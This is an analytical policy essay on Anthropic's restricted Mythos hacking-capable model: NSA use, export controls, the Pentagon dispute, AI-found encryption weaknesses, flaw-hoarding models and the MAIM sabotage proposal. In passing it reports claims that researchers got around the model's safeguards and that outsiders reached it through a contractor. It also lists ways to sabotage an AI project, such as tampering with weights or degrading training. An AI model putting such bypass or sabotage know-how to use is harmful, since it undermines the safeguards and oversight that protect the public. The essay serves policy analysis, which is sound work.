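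Restricted access could give a state some of the benefits of both fielding a model and keeping it. Its defenders and spies can use the model, while rivals can't send it millions of questions. It is hard to judge how well this worked with Mythos because almost everything known about the NSA's use of it comes from anonymous sources, although Anthropic's announcement, the government's order and the court rulings about the company are public.

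### Thousands of flaws and a short list of users

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Programmers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

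Anthropic attributes Mythos's ability to find software flaws to its general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, any laboratory that makes its models much better at coding will probably make them good at finding flaws too, even without access to Mythos. Anthropic expected the ability to spread soon, and described its programme, Project Glasswing, as an urgent attempt to use the model for defence first.

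Glasswing began with eleven outside partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave another $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. By June the programme had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

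The "thousands" figure is Anthropic's own count of flaws found, whether or not they have been repaired. The number repaired matters more to defenders and grows more slowly, because someone has to check each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what its partners had repaired.

For many of the flaws still unfixed in April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text describing the flaw. Once the flaw is fixed and Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the details when it published the code. This partly solves Green and Long's problem of proving a secret capability without revealing it. But until the text is released, outsiders can judge Mythos only by the few flaws already made public.

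Despite the short list of permitted users, unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside contractor by 20 April, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). This AI-written entry in an incident database mentions no actual harm. Such intruders don't get the weights, and they lose access to the model when the company finds them. But the risk grows as more organisations are given access. If each organisation had a 0.5 per cent chance of letting an outsider in each month (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so in a given month would be about 22 per cent with 50 organisations and 53 per cent with 150.

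### What is known about the NSA's use

The first reports came in April. Kanchwala (2026), in *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, relays an Axios story in which two unnamed sources said the NSA had access to Mythos Preview. A third source said other parts of the Defense Department were also using it. It was unclear what the NSA was doing with the model.

A day later, unnamed sources told Axios that CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, did not have the model, although Anthropic had briefed it on what Mythos could do (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). If both stories are right, the NSA had the model before the American government's main civilian defenders did. Nobody has shown that the government intended this. The administration had spent a year cutting CISA's capacity, which may have slowed the agency down.

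The most important claim appeared in June. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a report that the agency was using Mythos for offensive work and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Offensive work could mean anything from studying foreign software to breaking into a foreign network, so the report is reasonable evidence that the NSA was preparing operations with Mythos. It doesn't establish whether the agency has used the model against a live target or what it gained.

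Lending six engineers to the NSA would take little capacity from Anthropic's research. The company's research teams had at least 130 people in March, so even if all six came from those teams, they would be less than 5 per cent of the research staff. The military benefit could be large if the agency found ways into networks that it could not otherwise enter, but it would keep such a success secret.

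### The test on classified American systems

Also in June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified ..." within hours. *The Economist* cited the remark, and it spread widely online. The magazine's defence editor later wrote that a US official had told him Warner had misunderstood. The official said the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack their own organisation's networks to find weaknesses.

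An unnamed official also told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive classified systems within hours. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes finding a weakness from exploiting it, and the official did not say that Mythos had exploited the flaws.

The milder version is more believable, because Warner was repeating a conversation and both corrections describe a test, though the two corrections may come from the same official. Even the milder version is bad news for the United States, because classified networks are supposed to be among its best protected, and a rival who got inside one with an equally good model could presumably find the same flaws just as fast.

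### Spying and defence with the same model

The NSA spies on foreign networks and also helps protect American classified ones. Both run many of the same operating systems and browsers. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw, the agency can no longer use it against anyone who installs the update. But if the agency keeps a flaw secret, American banks and hospitals remain vulnerable to it, as possibly do the agency's own computers.

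Intelligence agencies had this conflict long before AI, but Mythos makes it sharper because the spies and the defenders are using the same model on the same code and will tend to find the same flaws. If the agency found 100 flaws in software that Glasswing partners maintain, and the partners found and repaired 15 per cent of those remaining each month, half would be gone in a little over four months. These numbers are invented, but such flaws would probably be repaired far sooner than the one in OpenBSD, which lasted 27 years, so saving them for a future war looks like a poor plan.

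The conflict is weaker for software that no Glasswing partner maintains, such as programs an adversary's military has written for itself. Repairs to Windows or Linux don't fix the flaws in those programs, and leaving those flaws unrepaired does not endanger American hospitals. An agency that wanted both to spy and to defend could keep those flaws secret while reporting any it finds in common software. It is not publicly known whether the NSA does this.

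A flaw that only Mythos can find is useful to the NSA alone until a rival has an equally good model, after which the rival may use it against the United States. This favours spending the first months mostly on repairs. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the policy institute IAPS, Rosen and Covino write that restricted access gives defenders an advantage only if agencies share what they learn quickly enough for people to patch the flaws. They want the Director of National Intelligence to collect warnings about AI risks and send them to agencies like CISA. CISA had no access to Mythos in April, which suggests that the government was far from having such a system.

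### The order on foreign nationals

By June Anthropic had released two newer models. Mythos 5 was still limited to selected users, while Fable 5 was sold to the public with safeguards that blocked most hacking work. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody.

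The two sides disagree about the reason for the order. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced it to an American company that had approached senior officials. The company was worried that researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and gained access to its full hacking ability.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much less serious problem. The company had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and it determined that other public models could find them too. It also argued that if the government withdrew every model whose safeguards someone could partly get around, no company could release a model.

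The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of the size of the problem, mainly because the government backed down so fast. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rules on Mythos 5. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that by 1 July Commerce had agreed to lift the controls on both models. But the government may have had evidence it did not share, and Anthropic had a lot of money at stake.

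The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, because the software stays where it is. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for a licence rule covering every foreign person anywhere. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. If courts accept the department's reading, the American government could restrict almost any frontier model by letter, within hours and without a new law.

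### The NSA loses part of its access

Two unnamed people told Defense One that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the order. Some analysts heard about it on a Friday in June. One of the two people said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

The red teams seem to have lost the most. The US official who corrected Warner's story said they had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. If so, an order meant to keep the model from foreign spies also stopped Americans from using it to find vulnerabilities in US classified networks. The order treated citizens of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand like any other foreigners, although those countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. In the same month, soon after the order, the alliance warned that frontier AI could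 sharply change cyber threats within months.

The measure was meant to limit capability diffusion, but it also interfered with Anthropic's internal research, because the company's foreign employees could not legally use Mythos 5 for two weeks. Two weeks is too short to matter much. A permanent rule of this kind would be far more disruptive, because a company would have to divide its researchers by nationality or keep its best model out of its own research.

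On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. This followed an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary cooperation on new models. The government was now asking for the kind of restricted access that one company had decided on less than three months before.

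### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a danger to national security before the company announced Mythos. Claude had been the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that usually applies to foreign adversaries and keeps a company out of military contracts. Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began on 28 February.

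The government's main argument in court was about trust. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said in May that Anthropic might well add new limits later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that if a government distrusts a supplier, it can simply stop buying from it.

Judges have disagreed about whether the designation is lawful. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under another law (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that a model with too many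 restrictions might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions it had stated openly (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

The majority's worry is reasonable in principle, since a commander who does not own a model can't be sure it will do what he asks next month. But the Commerce Department caused the Mythos 5 shutdown in June, which was unrelated to Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons. A state that relies on a company's model can lose it because the company refuses a particular use, the military bans the company, or a different department restricts the model for its own reasons.

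The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly slowly, over about seven months, which is nearly as long as the American lead over China in AI. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

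Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whatever one thinks of the dispute. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. He is a party to the dispute, but if he is even partly right, the Pentagon lost little in everyday work by changing suppliers. Another official at the same conference described a larger loss, unrelated to the choice of company. With Claude at home, this official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where the AI tools could not yet run agents or read an inbox.

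Mythos was harder to replace, at least in April. The simplest explanation for the NSA's use of a blacklisted company's model is that the agency thought nothing else was as good. That gave Anthropic some power over the government, but only while the company was ahead.

The government could avoid much of this by paying for its own copy of a model's weights, to run on its own classified computers under terms agreed in advance. It would then have to guard the weights, and the copy would be out of date within months unless the company kept supplying new ones. Punishing a supplier makes such cooperation less likely. Vincent later reported that 17 former officials, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former National Security Adviser, asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. They warned that the ruling put every defence contractor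 at risk. AI companies have plenty of civilian customers, and some may decide that military work isn't worth the risk.

### How long Mythos stayed ahead

The restrictions kept other people from using Mythos. They could not stop other developers from building something as good, and at least one American company may have done so very quickly:

| Model | When | Time since 7 April | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
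| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | By mid-May | About 5 weeks | Rosen and Covino: "reportedly" similar hacking ability |
| China's Kimi K3 | July | 3 to 4 months | Still well behind the strongest American models in British and American government tests |
| A Chinese equal to Mythos Preview | November or December | 7 to 8 months | Projection from Rosen and Covino's estimate of the usual gap |

The first row is less certain than it looks. Rosen and Covino write "reportedly" without naming a test. In its June statement, Anthropic said of GPT-5.5 only that it could do what the disputed demonstration had done, which was far less than Mythos's best work. Anthropic was therefore plausibly alone for at least five weeks, and possibly for several months. The period would be longer if counted from when Anthropic first had the model, since some partners had been using it for weeks before the announcement.

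For American security, when China catches up matters more than when OpenAI does. The projection puts China's date at about the present, but it assumes that Chinese developers are as far behind in hacking as in everything else. Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking than in coding, so China may well need longer. Anthropic's precautions probably contributed to the gap, since the company had seen no attempts to distil Mythos by September, but most of the gap would have existed anyway.

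The restrictions did keep criminals and foreign agencies from using Mythos itself in the meantime. If Anthropic had sold the model to the public in April without strong safeguards, anyone with a credit card could have searched for the same flaws on the same day as Apple and Microsoft. The defenders' head start had some value even if it lasted only five weeks, though how much depends on how many flaws they fixed in that time.

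In October Anthropic replaced the hand-picked list with three levels of access for which security professionals can apply, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. On 9 November it released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Whether the NSA still has access to Mythos is not public. If the Pentagon's withdrawal from Anthropic's tools covers the NSA, the agency has lost access to the model it was keen to use in April.

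A product now on general sale has the ability that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell in April, and safeguards keep most customers from using that ability. Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a way around all of Fable 5's safeguards at once, but that somebody probably would eventually. It had written in April that defending the world's computer systems might take years. The restrictions gave defenders a head start of five weeks to perhaps eight months.

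## AI discoveries that weaken encryption, and the choice to use, hide or fix a flaw

On 2 December 2026 the American government announced that AI companies had privately told it about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use. Officials did not name the encryption or say how badly it was affected, but they urged the owners of sensitive systems to replace their encryption sooner. The companies had made the discoveries with unreleased models, so their internal research had produced something directly useful to both spies and defenders.

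### What the government and the companies said

The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA sounded more worried in its own release that day. It told owners of networks that hold classified information to speed up their upgrades immediately, and said that the discoveries, alongside the older concern about quantum computers, presented a "significant threat". Both descriptions can be accurate if the weakness is hard to exploit now but likely to become easier.

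The agencies want everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, methods that should withstand a large quantum computer if anyone builds one. These methods also help against the new discoveries because they rely on different mathematics. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets America's civilian encryption standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum methods and would soon bring forward the dates for retiring older ones. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no algorithms either.

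In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

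*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report, based on anonymous sources, that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messages and banking apps. Anthropic had reportedly known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November.

Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a calculation that is easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. Reversing it for P-256, a common version, should take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a discovery cut the work to 2<sup>100</sup> steps, the same computer would still need about 40,000 years, but at 2<sup>80</sup> steps it would need about two weeks. Cryptographers might call P-256 "broken" in either case. *Yes, P-256 is probably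 cooked* (int08h, 2026) concludes that P-256 is probably significantly weaker than people had thought, but says the extent is unknown.

### Anthropic's published lattice results

Many people confused these secret findings with research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. The published research concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It affects the new encryption because two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices. The secret findings affect the old encryption that people are supposed to replace.

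An unreleased Claude model found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind both standards. No existing quantum computer could carry out the attack. According to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries*, it is considerably slower than existing methods at today's key sizes and beats them only at much larger ones. A panel of independent cryptographers found that it would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

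Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice, but it still recommends both standards. That is reasonable, because the old methods have a more serious weakness than a theoretical attack. The result does support the NSA's advice to build systems that can change algorithms quickly, since AI may find problems in the replacements too.

### What the warning gave away

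The government's warning revealed to rivals that AI can find weaknesses in widely used encryption and gave them clues about where to look. The NSA told operators in its guidance to remove several methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, but allowed a larger version of RSA, an older method, as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). It did not say that anyone had broken the methods on its list, but the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the guidance the same day that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*).

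The NSA could hardly have avoided hinting at the affected method, because operators need a list of what to remove and rivals can read it too. Specialists therefore guessed the method in less than a day, though they could not be certain they were right.

The government may also have given up future intelligence. Foreign armies and ministries can follow the advice too, and once they do, the NSA will not be able to use the weakness to read their new messages. Whether the agency knew about it before the companies did is secret. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Perhaps the agency cared more about protecting American systems than about spying, or perhaps it expected the secret to get out. Two companies already knew about the weakness, and the head of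 a third, the internet company Cloudflare, said publicly that he had been briefed.

The government kept the method itself secret. A rival that guesses which encryption is weak still has to work out how to attack it, which could take months or longer. The NSA also keeps any encrypted messages it has already collected, and if the weakness proves practical to exploit, it can read them even after their senders upgrade their encryption.

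Withholding the details also had drawbacks. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the lack of information led to online fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within weeks. Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that bring down important systems. Publishing the method would help attackers far more than defenders, who only need to know what to replace. But once specialists had guessed which encryption was affected, officials would have lost little by naming it and saying roughly how much weaker it was.

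### Why stored messages make delay costly

The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Suppose an embassy sends a cable in January 2027 that must stay secret for ten years, then upgrades its encryption in 2028. If a rival has a copy and learns to break the old encryption in January 2029, it can read the cable eight years too early. An upgrade protects only messages sent after it, so each month of delay adds a month of messages that nobody can protect later.

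Digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a piece of software, can be less urgent to replace because a forged signature works only on a system that still accepts the old kind. An owner who upgrades before the attack exists is safe. But the NSA warns that some equipment has its signature checks built into hardware that owners may never be able to update.

In June President Trump ordered agencies to finish the whole change by 2035. The most important systems have until 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for signatures. If Anthropic found the weakness in October 2026 and Chinese companies are about eight months behind, one of them might find it around June 2027, at least two and a half years before the first deadline. This is a rough guess, because China may be further behind or closer in mathematics than in AI generally, and the weakness may be of little practical use. Still, the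 2030 date looks too late, and NIST seems to agree, since it plans to bring its dates forward.

### EternalBlue

The NSA has kept a serious flaw secret before and lost control of it. Its EternalBlue tool broke into Windows computers through a flaw in how they shared files over a network. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. They said it had produced a great deal of intelligence, and one compared using it to fishing with dynamite.

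A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained EternalBlue and other NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue in April. In May the ransomware WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting hospitals across England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion.

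Microsoft released a fix two months before WannaCry, but many computer owners had not installed it. If the NSA had reported the flaw years earlier, far more computers would have been safe by 2017. This does not prove the agency was wrong to keep the flaw secret, since outsiders cannot judge the value of five years of intelligence, and the attackers might have found another way in. But the hospitals and companies that suffered the damage had no say in the decision.

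Using the tools may also have let a rival copy some of them before the leak, as can happen when a drone is captured. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of related NSA tools since 2016. It suggested that the group had rebuilt them after observing an American attack.

### How the US government decides whether to report a flaw

Since a single agency may value spying too highly, the American government has a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules that the White House published in November 2017, it works roughly as follows:

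1. An agency that learns of a zero-day reports it to a secretariat at the NSA.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies. Any with an interest say whether they want to report the flaw to the product's maker or keep it secret.
3. If they cannot agree, a board with members from ten departments and agencies decides. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and what intelligence it could provide.
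4. The board reviews any flaw it keeps every year.

Soghoian thinks that the process is biased towards secrecy and that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions. He adds that the process probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If he is right, the omission is serious, because thousands of products can share the same mathematics and no single maker can repair it for everyone.

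The process was also a poor fit for the discoveries of 2026 because private companies had made them. Anthropic and OpenAI could have published what they found, or told nobody. They say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so the companies and a few officials seem to have made those decisions together.

### Axelrod and Iliev's model

Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who favoured saving new weapons for war, later helped to work out when a state should use a secret flaw. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, consider a state that knows how much is at stake this year but only the odds for later years. It has to choose a threshold, T, and use the flaw whenever the stakes are at least that high. Their model has three other main quantities:

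- *P*, persistence, is the chance that the flaw will still work next year if the state does not use it.
- *S*, stealth, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state does use it.
- *w* is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now.

The value of the flaw to the state is then:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Here Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that this year's stakes, *s*, reach the threshold, and G(T) is the average gain when they do.

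Suppose that a die roll sets the stakes each year, *w* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.5. With a threshold of 3, the state uses the flaw on four rolls out of six and gains 4.5 on average. If *P* is 0.9, the flaw is worth 3 / (0.19 + 0.24), or about 7.0. The other thresholds give these values:

| Use the flaw when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always use it) | 6.4 | **6.4** |
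| 2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 3 | **7.0** | 5.8 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The state should wait for stakes of 3 or more if *P* is 0.9, but use the flaw at once, whatever the stakes, if *P* is 0.6. Using a flaw lowers its chance of lasting another year from *P* to *S*, which reduces its future value to the state by w(P − S)V. When *P* is 0.9, that loss is about 2.5, so the state gains by using the flaw at stakes of 3 but not at 2. When *P* is 0.6, the loss is only about 0.6, so the state gains even at stakes of 1. In this example, immediate use becomes the best policy once *P* falls below about two-thirds.

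Rare but very large stakes, such as those in a major war, make waiting more attractive. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a state with *P* at 0.9 should wait for stakes of 16 or more, while one with *P* at 0.6 should still use the flaw for any stakes above 1.

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It relied on four zero-days, and losing any one could have ruined the attack. If each had a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year (an invented figure), the chance of all four lasting that long would have been only 66 per cent. The worm also escaped detection for 17 months. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favoured using it soon, and the attackers apparently did.

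### How often others find the same flaw

Before modern AI, people seldom found the same flaw independently. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years were discovered by a second person, which would put *P* close to 1. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private stock of more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated an annual rate of 15 to 20 per cent for a set of widely used programs.

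These figures imply that *P* is between 0.8 and 0.99, so in the die example a state should wait for stakes of at least 2, 3 or 4. The true rates were probably higher, because a spy agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret would not appear in the data.

Axelrod and Iliev expected *P* to fall as more people searched for flaws. AI adds far more searching, and developers train their models on much of the same public code and mathematics, so the models will probably find many of the same flaws. In the die example, using a flaw immediately is best if others have at least a one-in-three chance of finding it within a year. Two cases from 2026 suggest that AI could raise the chance that high.

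In July Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Mythos recovered the equivalent of secret signing keys for two test keys within hours on one server. A separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked the same method by a different mathematical route. No working system used HAWK, but Anthropic found that HAWK's keys would need to be twice as long, which removes much of its appeal. The case shows that a secret flaw can become useless if a rival finds a different weakness in the same method, because the owners will then replace the whole method.

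The elliptic-curve discovery is a more important example, because OpenAI reportedly matched Anthropic's result within about a month. If that were typical, *P* over a year would be close to zero. But the public may hear mainly about discoveries that several laboratories made, since a discovery made by only one is easier to keep secret. It is also unclear whether OpenAI knew there was something to find. A Chinese company would probably take longer. A cautious state should expect a flaw found by its best model to stay secret for about as long as its lead lasts, which means months rather than the five years the NSA had with EternalBlue.

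### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is the gain from fixing one's own systems. It counts only what a state can get by attacking, so it gives no value to reporting the flaw. It also treats rediscovery as a loss only because the flaw may stop working. If a rival finds the flaw and keeps quiet, it still works, but the rival can use it too, and the model leaves out that harm.

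The model can include this by subtracting a yearly loss for leaving one's own computers exposed. In the die example with *P* at 0.9, an expected loss of 1 a year lowers the flaw's value from 7.0 to 4.8 and the best threshold from 3 to 2. At a loss of 2 a year, the state should use the flaw at once and can expect a value of only 2.7. Above 3.5 a year, it should report the flaw immediately. AI therefore weakens the case for hoarding, because more searching shortens a flaw's useful life and makes it more likely that a rival is using the same flaw.

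Staying exposed to a flaw in elliptic curves could do great harm, because American banks, companies and agencies depend on them. The harm would be close to zero if the flaw were in software that only a foreign army uses, and the original model works much better in that case.

Unlike breaking into a computer, reading intercepted messages on a state's own machines leaves no trace on the target's network, so *S* is nearly as high as *P*. If both are 0.9, using the flaw has no downside in the model, and the best policy is to read everything from the first day, for a value of about 18, rather than save the discovery for a war. The state might still reveal itself by acting on what it reads. Its main choice, however, is between reading other people's messages and protecting its own.

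A government that finds a flaw in an encryption method can warn people to upgrade and still read the messages it stored before they did. The United States has publicly chosen protection, and nobody outside the government knows whether it is also reading old messages. Rivals can do the same with American messages they have stored, so a warning does not end the danger for either side.

Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that their model has only one attacker, and they suggest extending it to two sides that can attack each other. They also point out that the gains from an attack are hard to estimate because it can alarm other countries or set a precedent. A two-sided version might be more worrying, because if several states use AI to find secret flaws that will soon stop being useful, each has a reason to use them early, even in a minor dispute.

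### Whether to look for weaknesses at all

A company could try to avoid the problem by not looking for flaws. On 30 November, *The Information* reported (as quoted by int08h) that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. He feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The fields he wanted them to avoid included discrete logarithms, which must be hard to compute for elliptic-curve cryptography to be secure.

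Five days later, OpenAI and Anthropic defended such research in their joint statement. They wrote that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American laboratories are not the only ones looking. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping develop new attacks. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants only a small, supervised team to do the work.

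The best policy is probably for American companies to keep looking for weaknesses in encryption, even though each discovery creates a secret that someone could leak or steal. If they stopped, rivals would probably find the same weaknesses within a year or two, and the United States might not hear about them. Government agencies and companies had planned to take years to upgrade their encryption, and they sped up only after someone had looked for weaknesses.

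## The proposal to deter secret AI projects by threatening sabotage

In December 2026, the American government announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in current encryption. The announcement also showed other governments how little they knew about those models. A government that fears what else a rival's hidden AI can do may act before it finds out. Keeping AI for internal research can therefore provoke a rival, even if the AI's owner never uses it against anyone.

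The best-known plan for managing this danger is to make the threat of sabotage explicit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack on the other would be destroyed in return.

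### From spying to missiles

Under MAIM, states would sabotage any project meant to give one country sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that rivals would find such a project intolerable because its owner could dominate them if it succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if people lost control of the AI. The main warning sign would be fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed. Even if this made AI development only ten times faster overall, it would fit a decade of progress into a year.

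A rival could respond in increasingly drastic ways:

1. It spies on the project, for example by reading the developers' messages.
2. It sabotages the project secretly. Insiders tamper with the weights or the training data, or hackers degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might blame bad luck.
3. It attacks openly by computer, for instance by disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply.
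4. It strikes the data centre or its power plant with missiles.
5. It threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is fairly easy and the defences are poor. No one can reliably protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. States would therefore need no treaty, only a shared understanding that a rival would disable any attempt at an AI monopoly.

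Under the proposal, governments would also try to make the standoff safer. They would agree on what each step of escalation means, build large data centres far from cities, and leave them unfortified, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They would also use inspections to tell dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services.

The same paper urges states to field AI in their armed forces. It notes that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it in the Second. It recommends a secure supply of drones and the use of AI in military command and cyberattacks, with people approving the most serious decisions. Under MAIM, states would therefore tolerate a system like Maven but threaten to sabotage a hidden project to automate AI research, even if its owner said it was peaceful.

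### When a rival would attack

In the simplest model, the rival attacks when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the leader will come to dominate it, *D* is how much it would lose if that happened, and *C* is how much it would lose by attacking, including from any retaliation. If *D* is 100 and *C* is 30 (both invented), the rival attacks once *p* exceeds 0.3.

Suppose the true value of *p* is 0.1. A rival that can see this expects to lose 10 by waiting, so it waits. If secrecy makes the rival consider 0.1 and 0.6 equally likely, its estimate is 0.35, and it attacks a project that posed little threat.

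Secrecy can also protect a dangerous project, as the last row shows:

| What the rival knows | Its estimate of *p* | Expected loss from waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* is 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | Wait |
| *p* is 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | Attack |
| *p* is 0.1 or 0.6, equally likely | 0.35 | 35 | Attack |
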